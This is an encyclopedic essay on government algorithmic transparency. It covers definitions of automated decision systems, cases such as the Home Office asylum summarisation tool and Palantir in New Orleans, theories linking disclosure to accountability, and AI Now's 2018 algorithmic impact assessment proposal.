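# Government algorithmic transparency: disclosure duties, accountability tools and the case for public pressure

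## Automated decisions in government and what it means to account for them

Government algorithmic transparency means that public bodies disclose the automated systems they use to make or shape decisions about people. These systems help determine who receives a benefit, whom a fraud inspector visits and how an official reads an asylum claim. Since about 2018, some governments have adopted rules that oblige or encourage agencies to list their systems, describe them and study their likely harms. Much of the case for these rules rests on the claim that outsiders who can see a bad system will press the agency to fix it. Only 18% of countries require disclosure of government algorithmic systems, according to the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026), where it is the lowest-scoring indicator.

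### What counts as an automated decision system

An automated decision system is software that makes or materially shapes an official decision, together with the people and procedures around it. In *Algorithmic accountability for the public sector* (2021), the Ada Lovelace Institute, AI Now Institute and Open Government Partnership recommend a model definition by the legal scholar Rashida Richardson. Under that definition, a system counts, however simple its software, if it uses computation to "aid or replace" government judgments that affect people's opportunities, access, liberties, rights or safety.

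In a simple case, a benefits office can run a program that compares a household's declared income with a legal limit and refuses the claim if the income is higher. A clerk could make the same comparison by hand. The program can still harm many people if it uses an outdated limit or the wrong month's income.

A fraud-risk score gives software a larger role. The software assigns each claimant a number meant to reflect the chance of fraud, and officials investigate the people with the highest numbers. SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, worked broadly this way. A high score can lead officials to investigate one claimant and not a neighbour in much the same circumstances, though the score does not itself result in a refusal.

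Governments have started using language models more recently. Since April 2026, all asylum caseworkers at the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, have had Asylum Case Summarisation, a tool that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to summarise interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that caseworkers who used the tool in pilots took 23 minutes (32%) less time to review a transcript than a comparison group. Specialists checked every summary before caseworkers used it and rejected 9% as inaccurate or incomplete.

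The minister Alex Norris (2026), in *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, called the tool that summarises transcripts an aid that cannot decide a claim, and said that caseworkers must read all the evidence themselves. The campaign group Open Rights Group, in *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (2026), objects that the model writes new text, and so can omit or reframe a fact that could decide a claim. Both descriptions can be true. A sample check in the pilot found decisions of similar quality with and without the tool, though caseworkers had logged only 334 cases with it and 95 without. But the tool saved time by speeding up the review of transcripts, and careful reading of the transcript is supposed to catch a bad summary, which seems reason enough to count the tool as one that shapes decisions.

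Agencies have an interest in the narrower reading. Canada's immigration department used Chinook, software that shows an officer an applicant's details in a single row and offers ready-made reasons for refusal. When an applicant challenged a refusal in *Mehrara v. Canada* (2024), the department described Chinook as only a visual display. The court agreed that the software had not constrained the officer's reasoning, and it did not give the applicant the officer's working notes (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, 2026). The department deleted Chinook's spreadsheets daily, so they no longer existed.

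### Why outsiders often do not know a system exists

American governments buy most of their AI from companies, often under purchasing rules that are decades older than the technology. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 19 employees in seven US cities, five of which had no capacity to develop AI. A large purchase goes through a request for proposals, scored bids, a contract and in some cities a council vote, which may leave records that an outsider can find. But much of the AI that the employees described arrived in other ways. Staff used government purchasing cards for AI that cost less than a set limit, opened free online accounts, or joined contracts that other governments had already signed. Foundations, universities and companies also donated software. Palantir, a data-analysis company, gave New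 Orleans its predictive policing technology. Vendors also added AI features to programs that cities already had under contract.

One IT director told the researchers that the city's own technology office struggled to notice cheap purchases until after the fact. The researchers spoke to nineteen people, found through personal contacts and weighted towards large cities, so the study cannot establish how common this is. But it shows how a city can fail to tell the public about a system without anyone deciding to hide it.

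Another objection to disclosure is that companies spend heavily on these systems and would have less reason to build them if rivals could copy them from public documents. As *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) explains, the US Freedom of Information Act accommodates this objection by letting agencies withhold trade secrets. Some public bodies have even claimed trade secrecy for software they wrote themselves, which is harder to defend because an agency has no market share to lose.

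Vendors make the same argument to the agencies that buy from them. Employees told Johnson and colleagues that some companies had cited intellectual property when refusing to supply accuracy figures by demographic group or to say whether they would train their models on city data. Agencies cannot publish information that vendors withhold from them. In a city that required an AI review before any purchase, one director declined to buy a system because the vendor called basic performance information proprietary. In other cities, reviewers could not block the purchase, and it went ahead.

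People affected by automated decisions might raise the alarm if they knew software was involved. But according to Open Rights Group, Britain's Home Office does not tell asylum claimants when a model has summarised their case, and by October 2026 it had not added the tool to the government's public collection of algorithm records. An ordinary refusal letter also gives claimants no reason to ask whether software was used.

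### Accountability as a relation

In everyday use, "accountability" is a term of praise for any open and decent institution. The public administration scholar Mark Bovens defined it more narrowly in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), as a relation between an actor and a forum, and writers on algorithms have since adopted his definition. The actor, here a government agency, must explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Courts, parliaments, audit offices, inspectors, professional bodies and journalists can all serve as forums.

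The obligation to give an account can be informal, but it has to exist. An agency that publishes information when it likes, to nobody in particular, is not giving an account in this sense. The agency must also face possible consequences. Bovens includes these in the definition because the possibility of a sanction separates being held to account from "non-committal provision of information", though some scholars would require only reporting and debate. The sanction does not have to be a fine or a court order, and a body other than the forum can impose it. An audit office that exposes waste usually cannot enforce a remedy, but parliament can put pressure on the minister, and the minister on the agency.

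Transparency is therefore not enough for accountability, as Bovens says outright. Open records give forums material to examine, but publication does not ensure that any particular forum will examine it. Bovens is also unsure whether interest groups, charities and citizens' panels are full forums, since they often cannot pass judgment or impose sanctions. This is awkward for disclosure schemes, which rely on such groups to read what is published.

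The asylum tool shows that the elements of accountability can be far apart in time. The Home Office made information public in April 2025, when it published its pilot evaluation. Questioning followed between March and August 2026, when two MPs, Bell Ribeiro-Addy and Carla Denyer, put eleven written questions to ministers. Open Rights Group based a briefing on the answers, two ministerial letters and six responses to information requests. The group campaigns to ban AI from immigration decisions and its interpretation reflects that aim, but the material is official. According to the briefing, Home Office experts checked 0.3% of the summaries that the tool generated between April and July, whereas specialists had checked every summary in the pilot.

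In the autumn, it was still unclear whether anyone with authority would pass judgement on this. The Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, who monitors the Home Office's work in this area, had asked the campaigners for more information while choosing topics for the next year's inspections, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The inspectorate would not confirm that it was considering the tools, but pointed to its finding from the previous year that the effectiveness and reliability of one of them "were varied". The Home Office replied that it regularly monitors the tools and had already promised updated evaluations.

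### Four things an agency can disclose

An agency can disclose one aspect of a system and not the rest. The minimum disclosure is that the system exists, along with its name, its owner and the decision it affects. People need this information before they can ask for more.

Explaining how a system works takes more than a general description, which can mislead. FST, a program used in criminal cases, estimates how strongly a DNA sample points to a defendant. Its source code became available for audit only because a court ordered its release. The audit found a step that left out weakly informative parts of the DNA, which later proved to overstate the likelihood of guilt. Neither the method nor the documentation had revealed this step. Courts are still reluctant to order disclosure. Cen and colleagues found 24 proceedings in which the parties disputed access to the source code of TrueAllele, a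 program based on the same method, and the court declined to order disclosure in 21 of them.

Even complete code does not show how well a system performs across groups, because that depends on the people it is used on. If a system errs in 5% of all cases, but in only 3% of cases for a group that makes up nine-tenths of claimants, its error rate for the remaining tenth is 23%, since 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 23 = 5. The overall figure hides this difference. Detecting it requires enough outcome records for each group, and the Home Office's pilot was too small to test for differences on every characteristic. Outsiders rarely get the data they need. The Dutch government refused a technical audit of SyRI, and *Access Denied* (2025) reports that the British government dropped a biased immigration algorithm in 2020 after a legal challenge but never shared further information about it.

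A person affected by a decision usually wants to know why the system produced that result in their own case. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin defendant objected to the use of COMPAS, a commercial risk score, at his sentencing. He could see the score and the answers and criminal history that went into it, but not the proprietary calculation, so he could not tell whether the result reflected something about him or the average record of people like him. The state's supreme court held that this disclosure satisfied due process, but it required future reports to include a written warning that the method is proprietary, that the scores rest on group data and that no study had validated them on Wisconsin's population.

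### The tools and how they fit together

An algorithm register is a public list in which government bodies describe the automated systems they use. It mainly shows that these systems exist and partly explains how each one works.

An impact assessment is a structured study of a system's likely effects on people, which an agency conducts before or while using the system. Planners and environmental regulators used such studies long before anyone applied them to software. *Obligations to assess* (Oduro, Moss and Metcalf, 2022) describes their main purpose as giving people with competing interests a common basis for arguing about a decision and its trade-offs.

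In an independent audit, someone outside the agency tests the system's inputs and outputs for a fault such as racial bias, or checks whether its use meets a legal standard. With notice and appeal, the agency tells a person about the decision in their case, and that person can present evidence and contest the decision before a neutral body.

A freedom-of-information request is a legal demand by a member of the public for documents that an agency holds. The requester has to know roughly what to ask for, and the agency can claim exemptions. Open Rights Group (2026), in *New report*, complains that British officials routinely cite national security to refuse requests about AI in immigration or to redact the answers. Agencies also fear that people will game a fraud detector once they know how it works. This concern is sometimes valid, but it is easy to overuse. When New York's city council debated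 a bill on police surveillance technology, experts testified that the disclosures it required were far too general to help anyone evade the systems.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, AI Now Institute and Open Government Partnership collected more than 40 accountability policies from over 20 national and local governments and sorted them into eight kinds. The right-hand column below compares each kind with Bovens's relation.

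| Kind of policy | Example | What it adds to the relation |
|---|---|---|
| Principles and guidelines | UK Data Ethics Framework | A standard for judging conduct, without legal force |
| Prohibitions and moratoria | Portland's ban on face recognition by city bureaus | A limit that no explanation can get round |
| Public transparency | Registers in Amsterdam and Helsinki | Information for any forum that looks |
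| Impact assessments | Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | The agency's own account of likely harm |
| Audits and regulatory inspection | Netherlands Court of Audit's study of algorithms | An independent account to set against the agency's |
| Independent oversight bodies | West Midlands Police's ethics committee | A standing forum, in this case only advisory |
| Rights to hearing and appeal | The EU's General Data Protection Regulation | A forum for one person's case |
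| Procurement conditions | Amsterdam's standard contract clauses | A duty on the vendor to meet set terms |

In 2021 the enforceable elements of accountability were the least developed. Most governments had acted through voluntary measures or executive decrees, without statutes behind them. Audits were largely ad hoc. Agencies mostly carried out their own impact assessments for internal use and often did not publish them. The policies came mainly from Europe and North America. Few were more than three years old, so there was little evidence yet on whether any of them worked.

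The classification covers only what governments do through law and policy. It leaves out investigative journalism, whistleblowing and campaigning, and it has no separate category for freedom-of-information laws, which predate the problem and apply to all kinds of documents. Much of what the public knows about the asylum tool came from campaigners who used those laws and from two MPs who asked questions on their behalf.

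## Why disclosure was expected to produce public pressure

Open Rights Group and the two MPs read what the agency released about the asylum tool, found fault with it and tried to make ministers answer, which is roughly what advocates of disclosure expect outsiders to do. The expectation is older than government AI. American lawmakers have long required factories, banks and hospitals to publish facts about their performance so that, as a book review in The American Prospect put it, "citizen groups and the press can identify and publicize organizational failures". The AI Now Institute applied the same reasoning to government software in 2018.

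### The argument in five steps

The pressure argument holds that disclosure improves government systems because outsiders read what is disclosed, find faults and make the agency face consequences. For example, if a benefits office disclosed how it scores claimants for fraud risk, outsiders could find faults in the scoring and press the office to fix them.

1. The agency discloses. The office publishes the fact that it uses the score, what goes into it and how often it wrongly flags people.
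2. A capable reader looks. A statistician at a charity has the time and the reason to go through the figures.
3. The reader finds a fault. Single parents turn out to be wrongly flagged at three times the rate of other claimants.
4. Someone imposes a cost. A court hears a challenge, a newspaper runs the story or a parliamentary committee summons the director.
5. The agency changes the system. The office corrects the score, restricts its use or drops it.

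One common definition of algorithmic transparency includes the steps between disclosure and public pressure. Diakopoulos and Koliska (2017) define it as disclosure "to enable monitoring, checking, criticism, or intervention by interested parties". In *State of the Evidence*, a review for the Open Government Partnership, Valderrama, Hermosilla and Garrido (2023) found that later work repeated this wording.

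A faulty system gets fixed this way only if all five steps happen. If each step had a 70% chance of happening once the earlier ones had, the whole sequence would finish about 17% of the time (0.7⁵). A disclosure law acts directly only on the first step, and perfect compliance would raise the figure only to 24% (0.7⁴), because the other four steps could still fail. The 70% is invented, but the same reasoning applies to other probabilities.

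The second step can be slow and difficult even for professionals. Reporters who wanted to test welfare-fraud models sent records requests to governments across Europe and needed nearly two years to gather their material, according to The Markup's *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (2023). Only Rotterdam gave them a model file, after a year of negotiation. They got the training data only because officials had unknowingly left it in the code behind some charts. The investigation was published six years after the city first used the model.

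An agency may fix a system before anyone complains, in which case steps two to four never take place. But it will do so only if it believes that someone would look for problems and that being caught would harm it.

### When disclosure changes behaviour

*Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) gives the fullest theory of how this works, based on a comparison of eighteen policies that force organisations to publish specific facts for a specific public purpose. It describes an "action cycle" in which the discloser publishes information, users take it in and change what they do, and the discloser notices and responds. A policy has effects if people act on the information, but it is effective only if the discloser's response serves the policy's aim. If nutrition labels led shoppers to buy biscuits with less sugar but more saturated fat, the labels would have an effect without being effective.

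In their account, information changes decisions when it becomes "embedded" in the routines people already use to make them. Users have to find the information valuable and easy to understand, and they have to have it when they make their choice. The same conditions apply to the discloser, who must notice the users' reaction, understand it and care about it.

Los Angeles County's restaurant grades meet every condition. Restaurants post their inspection results as an A, B or C at the entrance, where customers are deciding whether to eat. Restaurants with high grades gained revenue and those with a C lost it. Hygiene improved, and fewer people went to hospital with food-related illness. American rules on hazardous chemicals at work meet the conditions much less well. Employers must post data sheets, but workers could understand only about 60% of the contents, and one analysis found that only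 51% of sheets were even partially accurate in every section. Employers planning mass layoffs must give 60 days' notice, but by then they have already made the decision.

Fung and colleagues rated three of the eight most researched policies highly effective, three moderately effective and two ineffective. That is a respectable record, but most of the evidence concerns businesses that can lose customers or investors. People claiming benefits cannot switch to another ministry. The three authors suggest that public agencies care instead about constituency support, legitimacy and trust, so the penalty in step four will usually have to be political or legal.

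This makes mortgage lending a better guide than restaurants. American banks have had to publish data on their home loans since 1975, and the data have covered race, gender and income since Congress strengthened the law in 1989. Hardly any borrowers consult the figures, but community groups and economists used them to demonstrate racial discrimination and to bargain with individual banks. Banks had reason to respond because regulators consider a bank's service to its local communities when deciding whether to approve a merger. Banks tended to improve their lending shortly before they applied for approval. The policy therefore worked through expert readers and a sanction that another law had already created.

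Hospital report cards are harder to explain. New York began publishing death rates for heart surgery, and within three years it had the lowest risk-adjusted death rate for bypass operations of any state. Yet patients and insurers did not seem to use the reports, and better hospitals did not gain market share. In Pennsylvania, which published similar figures, more than half of heart surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients. Refusing these patients can improve a surgeon's published record even if the surgeon's work is no better. An agency under pressure over a published error rate could likewise change whom it counts.

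### The Toxics Release Inventory

Advocates of disclosure often cite the Toxics Release Inventory, which Congress created in 1986. Manufacturers with at least ten full-time employees had to report annually how many pounds of a listed chemical each plant released if they handled more than a set quantity of it. The Environmental Protection Agency put the reports in a public database, but the law did not require manufacturers to reduce their releases.

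As soon as reporting began, executives of some large companies promised to cut chemical releases by up to 90%. By the agency's count, reported releases of the chemicals that stayed on the list throughout fell by roughly 45% between 1988 and the late 1990s.

Little of the pressure came from people living near the plants. Home buyers, tenants and job seekers mostly ignored the data, and Fung and colleagues found that most advocacy groups had not built their core strategies on it. But the first figures shocked journalists and investors. Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, estimated that the average company in the data lost $4.1 million in stock market value on the day of the first release. The most consistent users were members of Congress and federal regulators, some of whom had wanted stricter controls on toxic chemicals for more than a decade but had lacked reliable figures to support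 their case.

Whether disclosure caused the fall is still in dispute. Nobody had collected comparable reports before the law, so there is no earlier trend to compare with the decline. Companies also estimated their own releases, and some achieved "paper reductions" by changing their definitions or estimation methods. Others switched to chemicals that were not necessarily less toxic. Bui and Mayer (2003) found that the reports barely moved house prices, which counts against the idea that neighbours were putting pressure on polluters. However, Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information as Regulation*, found that the companies whose shares fell most when their emissions were disclosed later cut those emissions more than others in their industry.

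Congress and regulators also tightened pollution rules in the same years. This is only partly a rival explanation, because officials used the inventory to argue for those rules and to choose enforcement targets. In terms of the five steps, they were both the capable readers and the people who imposed the consequences. The record therefore gives fair support to the claim that disclosure helps regulators who already want to act, but much weaker support to the claim that it can replace them. Fung and colleagues rate the policy moderately effective, which seems about right.

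Two details matter for anyone designing a similar disclosure duty for software. Journalists treated pounds as a measure of danger and named the "worst" polluters by weight, so a plant could improve its ranking by cutting a large quantity of a mild chemical while still releasing a small quantity of a potent one. A single accuracy figure for a government system could mislead people in the same way. The law also made chief executives sign their companies' reports. Some said that this made them pay attention to their total pollution for the first time, an effect that doesn't depend on anyone outside the company reading the report.

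### Why openness can lead nowhere

In *The Uncertain Relationship between Transparency and Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Jonathan Fox provides terms for describing how disclosure can fail. He calls transparency "opaque" when the information an institution releases is unreliable or does not reveal how the institution behaves in practice. "Clear" transparency reveals what the institution does and who is responsible. He also distinguishes soft accountability, or answerability, in which the institution has to explain itself, from hard accountability, which adds sanctions, compensation or repair.

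Fox argues that clear transparency can lead to answerability, or soft accountability, but that hard accountability requires institutions with the power to punish officials or remedy harm. The ministers who answered MPs' questions about the asylum tool were giving soft accountability. Publicity alone works through shame, which some officials do not feel. *Does more transparency improve accountability?* (Zúñiga, 2018), a review of the evidence on corruption, similarly concludes that the link between transparency and accountability depends on whether they are designed to support each other.

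Fox's doubts concern what happens after readers understand the information, while Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford doubt that readers will understand it. *Seeing without knowing* sets out ten limits to the common assumption that whoever can see inside a system knows how it works and can govern it. An agency can bury the important document under thousands of others. Exposure may change nothing if the people exposed hold all the power. Systems also change, so a reader who spends three months on the code of a model that the agency retrains every month becomes an expert on a model no longer in use. Ananny and Crawford recommend examining the whole arrangement of people, rules and software, and how its parts affect one another.

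In *Transparency ≠ Accountability*, remarks for a European Parliament round table, the technology researcher danah boyd (2016) went further, arguing that algorithmic transparency is technically untenable, "creates false hope" and obscures the politics at stake. This is too strong as a general claim. Mortgage data gave one side of the political dispute over lending new evidence, although it did not settle the dispute. The warning fits better where an agency offers publication as a substitute for a decision that someone ought to make, such as whether to score benefit claimants at all.

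Kemper and Kolkman (2019), in *Transparent to whom?*, concentrate on the second step and conclude that nobody can hold an algorithm accountable without a critical audience, meaning readers with the skill, time and motive to examine what an agency discloses. Governments usually publish for "the public", but most people will never open a page about a risk score, for the same good reasons that they never opened the chemical database. If the readers who matter are journalists, auditors, academics and specialist charities, a government that wants scrutiny has to publish what those readers need, and it depends on somebody paying them to read it. A disclosure duty does not create such readers. Banks faced well-organised community groups, but there may be no equivalent group watching the software of a mid-sized council.

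### Openness as a way to earn trust

Governments usually justify openness on the gentler ground that people will trust systems they know about. Transparency was the most frequent principle in the 84 sets of AI guidelines that Jobin and colleagues (2019) reviewed, and such documents commonly present it as a way to build trust. The British government commissioned a study of what would make people trust public algorithms before it settled on a format for its records.

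Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen of Utrecht University tested the idea in *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (2023). He divides transparency into accessibility, which means that independent experts can inspect an algorithm and its data, and explainability, which means that its results come with reasons people can understand. A representative sample of 897 Dutch people read invented scenarios. In one, an algorithm led to the refusal of a visa because the applicant had visited a "suspect country". The other concerned a decision to search a home on suspicion of welfare fraud, where officials have more discretion.

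Explanations raised trust in the algorithm in both scenarios. Valderrama and colleagues report that giving experts access made a difference only in the fraud case. Some of the added trust extended to the official who used the system. Grimmelikhuijsen concludes that access alone will not secure citizens' trust and warns that the effects vary with the kind of decision.

*A Replication of "Explaining Why the Computer Says No"* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2025) repeated the work in China and again found that explanations raised trust, but it found that access mattered too. FORRT's atlas of replications lists the outcome as mixed. The finding about explanations therefore looks fairly solid, unlike the claim that people care little about expert access.

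Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*, came closer to a real encounter by building a mock version of a system that the Dutch police use to give recommendations to the public. In a first survey experiment, 717 people saw a recommendation with no explanation, an account of the procedure, the reason for the result, or both. Every kind of explanation raised trust and made people more likely to follow the recommendation. A second experiment, with 1,005 people, added instructions on how to get the outcome they wanted. The researchers suggest that people may be responding to the visible effort to explain, whatever the explanation contains.

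If that is right, trust is a poor test of a disclosure scheme. An agency could raise trust by publishing a courteous paragraph about a system that wrongly flags thousands of people. The police experiments measured whether people trusted the recommendation, but gave them no way to find out whether it deserved their trust.

In an American experiment, Schiff, Schiff and Pierson (2022) showed 1,460 adults scenarios in which a child welfare agency or a court used a risk-scoring algorithm, and varied what was wrong with it. People who read that the public could not learn how the algorithm worked gave the government lower marks for trust and service quality. People who read that it was biased marked the government down further on every measure. The scenarios were hypothetical and the participants came from an online labour market, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But an agency with a biased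 system may lose more trust by revealing the bias than by keeping quiet, which would give it an incentive not to disclose.

### How the two aims lead to different designs

The imagined benefits office would publish different things depending on its aim. To earn trust, it would write a short page in plain language on why it uses the score, how staff check the results and what claimants can expect, but it would put most of its effort into the letters that explain individual decisions. To invite pressure, it would publish error rates for each group of claimants, the studies behind those rates, the name of the vendor, the official responsible and a dated record of every change to the model. Claimants might have no use for this detail, but a statistician or a lawyer would find the plain-language page useless without it.

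A register entry with layers can serve both groups of readers. Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato (2026), in *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?*, suggest a summary for general readers and a link to a model card, a structured sheet on how a model was built and how it performs. They found no field for such a link in the Dutch national standard, the standard shared by a group of European cities or a recent proposal for a German register.

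Layers do not resolve the conflict over which systems to include. An agency that wants to reassure people has reason to begin with its parking software, whereas an outsider looking for harm wants to see fraud detection first. Who should check the entries also depends on the aim. Peljto and colleagues observe that the body writing a register entry is typically the one using the system, and that nobody independent has to verify it. Self-reporting is cheap and may be enough for reassurance, but it is a weak basis for pressure because the agency that would face that pressure decides what its critics can read.

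Success should also be measured by better survey results if a scheme earns trust, but by the systems that agencies correct or cancel if it works through pressure. One later study collected 61 cancelled systems. A scheme that works through pressure may lower trust for a while by exposing the systems' faults.

### Objections to disclosure

The fear that people will game a fraud detector has some basis. If claimants learn that a recent change of address raises their fraud score, dishonest ones will leave an old address on file. Valderrama and colleagues found no reported case of anyone gaming a government algorithm in the studies they reviewed, but this is weak evidence that gaming is rare, because agencies had disclosed little and people who cheat successfully do not report it. A more convincing reply is that the office can keep the exact weights and thresholds secret and still publish the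 score's purpose, its error rates and the groups it flags most, which would help critics much more than fraudsters.

Security is a similar concern in policing and border control, and the EU's AI Act puts registrations from those fields in a section that the public cannot see. But an agency can still show an inspector or a court what it withholds from the public. Grimmelikhuijsen's idea of accessibility requires only that independent experts can examine the system. The drawback of disclosing only to officials is that one official body has to read the disclosures, find the faults and often impose the sanction too, and journalists will not notice if it does none of these.

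Disclosure also takes staff time, and the German proposal lists a low administrative burden among its goals. Advocates can answer that an agency ought to know its system's purpose, data and error rates anyway. If it must run a study to learn how often the score is wrong, the expense comes from testing it should already have done. Even so, this is a fair objection to long forms that nobody reads. The workplace chemical rules placed a heavy burden on employers, and researchers still disagree about whether the rules made workers safer. A disclosure duty is easier to defend if it covers only systems that affect important decisions and requires information that critical readers have asked for.

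Finally, vendors invoke commercial secrecy. Brauneis and Goodman (2018), who sent records requests to American governments about their predictive algorithms, answer that the public needs "knowledge sufficient to approve or disapprove of the algorithm's performance". They list eight kinds of information that would provide this, including the system's goal, the data it uses and leaves out, the main policy choices and the results of any validation studies. None of the eight requires disclosing source code. This information is enough for most purposes, but it would not expose every fault. The flaw in the DNA program FST was revealed only by its source code.

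## The AI Now proposal of 2018: impact assessments and a toolkit for advocates

In April 2018 the AI Now Institute, a research institute in New York, proposed a procedure that covers what agencies should publish, when they should publish it, and what a reader who finds a fault can do next. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018) wanted agencies to complete an impact assessment before acquiring an automated decision system, while objections could still stop the purchase. At the time, few agencies had any explicit duty to disclose their systems, so the public relied on what journalists, researchers and records requests had uncovered.

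### What an agency would have to do

The agency begins by publishing its own definition of an automated decision system. Reisman and colleagues leave the wording to each agency because the systems differ so much. A school authority's definition might cover statistical models that evaluate teachers, while a police force would have to include software that predicts where crime will happen, even though it profiles no individual. A definition that is too broad would require assessments even for spell-checkers, while one that is too narrow would leave out the software that assigns children to schools. An agency that believes it has no such systems must still publish its definition, so that outsiders can judge whether the belief is reasonable.

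It then describes its systems, assesses them and plans for outside scrutiny. Before the agency finally decides to use a new system, the public should have:

- the agency's definition of an automated decision system;
- a description of each existing and proposed system, including its purpose, its reach, the internal policies for using it, the timetable for introducing it and its potential impacts on people;
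- the agency's self-assessment, which covers possible inaccuracy, bias and harm to affected communities, and how the agency will deal with them;
- a plan for giving outside researchers access once the system is running.

The list does not include source code or specifically require error rates. But agencies would make vendors give up any claim to secrecy over testing, validation and unequal effects on different groups. Reisman and colleagues think a system's existence, its purpose and the agency's own assessment are unlikely to have real commercial value. They want agencies to settle secrecy claims before signing a contract, while the vendor is still trying to win it.

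The self-assessment has to be detailed enough for experts to check, with a non-technical summary for everyone else. The agency consults the people affected and argues that the system will do them more good than harm. It should consider harm from what a system denies people, as when lenders refuse mortgages by postcode, and from how it portrays them, as when Google's photo software labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas.

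Researchers would get access soon after a system's launch, for example within six months. They could study many systems from their inputs, outputs and simple information about the algorithm, though agencies would often have to supply training data or records of past decisions too. Explaining individual decisions is no substitute for this research, because an explanation of one police stop in New York would not have revealed that over 80% of the people stopped under stop-and-frisk were Black or Latino men. The agency would keep a public log of who had access, affected communities could suggest researchers, and the researchers would publish their findings.

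Outside auditing does more to create a critical audience than a duty to publish alone, but somebody has to pay for it. Reisman and colleagues warn that it could become "an unfunded tax on researchers" and suggest that legislators pay auditors or fund an independent body such as an inspector general.

Members of the public can comment on everything the agency has published. If the agency then refuses to fix a serious problem, they can complain to an oversight body or go to court, for example because the agency wrongly left a system off its list, accepted a vendor's excessive secrecy claims or overlooked an important harm. A successful challenge should be able to keep the system out of use. The agency renews each assessment regularly, perhaps every two years, and the public can comment on it and challenge it again. If nothing significant has changed, a minimal update is enough.

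### The environmental model

The procedure borrows from the environmental impact statement. A 1970 law requires US federal agencies to study how a proposed action would affect the "quality of the human environment". *Assembling Accountability*, a 2021 report from the research institute Data & Society, describes a typical case. In 2014 the oil company Anadarko wanted to drill dozens of gas wells on federal land in Wyoming. It hired consultants, who surveyed the air, soil, water, wildlife and archaeological remains. They compared the company's plan with a smaller one and with no drilling at all, and recommended ways to limit the damage. The Bureau of Land Management, which had to approve the project, published the statement and took comments before issuing the permit.

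The data protection impact assessment in European law is a closer parallel. The General Data Protection Regulation requires one when an organisation's use of personal data poses a high risk to people. Reisman and colleagues wanted a more public kind of assessment.

| | Environmental impact statement | Data protection impact assessment | AI Now's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Projects that need federal approval or money | High-risk uses of personal data by public bodies or companies | Public agencies' automated decision systems |
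| Who writes it | Often consultants hired by the developer | The organisation itself | The agency itself |
| Can the public read it? | Yes | Only if the organisation chooses | Yes |
| Public input | Compulsory comment period | Views of affected people "where appropriate" | Compulsory comment period |
| Who judges it | The agency that grants the permit, and the courts | The data protection authority | An oversight body or court, if someone brings a challenge |

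Public pressure can sometimes influence a data protection assessment. In 2020 Germany's public health authority conducted one for its Covid contact-tracing app. An interest group published a rival assessment and scientists criticised the plans in an open letter. After the outcry, the authority changed how the app would handle data. But the government had announced the app in advance, and it had drawn national attention. Volunteers would probably not write a rival assessment of a fraud score used in a local benefits office.

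As the last row of the table shows, AI Now's proposal leaves out one part of the model it borrows, which is approval by a separate body. Anadarko could not drill until such a body gave permission, whereas a police department that wants prediction software would write the assessment, receive the comments and make the decision itself, unless somebody took the matter further. Reisman and colleagues mention a stricter rule in Santa Clara County, California, where elected supervisors must approve new surveillance technology before anyone uses it, but they do not make such approval a general requirement. European data protection authorities can at least inspect an organisation and fine it without waiting for a member of the public to sue.

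The environmental procedure has a mixed record. Reisman and colleagues credit it with informing the public and making federal agencies more sensitive to environmental values, but concede that it has not solved environmental degradation. *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* (Watkins, Moss and colleagues, 2021) cites a well-known study from the 1980s of how the process helps development projects go ahead. Both can be true, since an agency may learn to take more care over a project it was always going to approve.

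### Palantir in New Orleans

The assessment is timed to give outsiders leverage. Reisman and colleagues write that before an agency signs a contract, "the public and elected officials can push back against deployment". Data & Society describes a similar route to change, in which people press their representatives for high standards, campaign to block or cancel a purchase, or sue. Reisman and colleagues present this pressure to agencies as a risk that early disclosure can reduce, since an agency that consults people first may avoid "political turmoil and backlash" later.

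AI Now's main example is New Orleans, which made an agreement with Palantir in February 2012. Because the software was a gift, it was less visible to the city council than a purchase would have been. It remained obscure for six years, until the reporter Ali Winston revealed in The Verge on 27 February 2018 that the police had been using it to predict crime. About two weeks later, by 14 March, a local newspaper was reporting that the mayor's office had ended the relationship.

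The speed of the reversal is good evidence that publicity can make a city drop a system, though publicity may not have been the mayor's only reason. It is only weak evidence that the system was faulty, because a mayor can cancel an embarrassing contract without finding out whether the software did any harm. Reisman and colleagues say only that the system "potentially reinforced" racial and other biases.

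The case provides even less evidence about disclosure rules, because a reporter brought the system to light, not a rule. Reisman and colleagues argue that an impact assessment would have exposed the system to rigorous review, and perhaps rejection, before the police used it. That is plausible if the police had carried one out. A rule that applied only to purchases would have missed a gift, so the proposal covers every system, however the agency acquires it.

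But a department could still hide a system by leaving it off the list. The remedy for an omission is a public challenge, and people can't challenge the omission of a system they don't know exists. To find out about it, they would again need a reporter, a whistleblower or an auditor with the power to search the department's records.

### Who decides what counts as an impact

Data & Society says it does not aim to criticise any particular proposal, but its comparison of five established kinds of impact assessment applies closely to AI Now's. It warns against "actor/forum collapse", in which the body that should explain itself also judges the explanation. Rules that let organisations choose how to demonstrate compliance tend to produce superficial checklists, and critics soon made this objection to Canada's questionnaire. Watkins and colleagues, mostly from the same institute, call this danger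 "superficial self-regulation".

Even a conscientious agency has to choose what to measure. Data & Society distinguishes a harm, which someone suffers, from an impact, which is what an assessor measures in its place. If hiring software makes more mistakes about women than about men, the difference in error rates is the impact, and a woman's unfair exclusion from a job is the harm. An assessment that measures only errors will miss the harm that accurate software can do, since face recognition that identified everyone correctly could still frighten people away from a protest.

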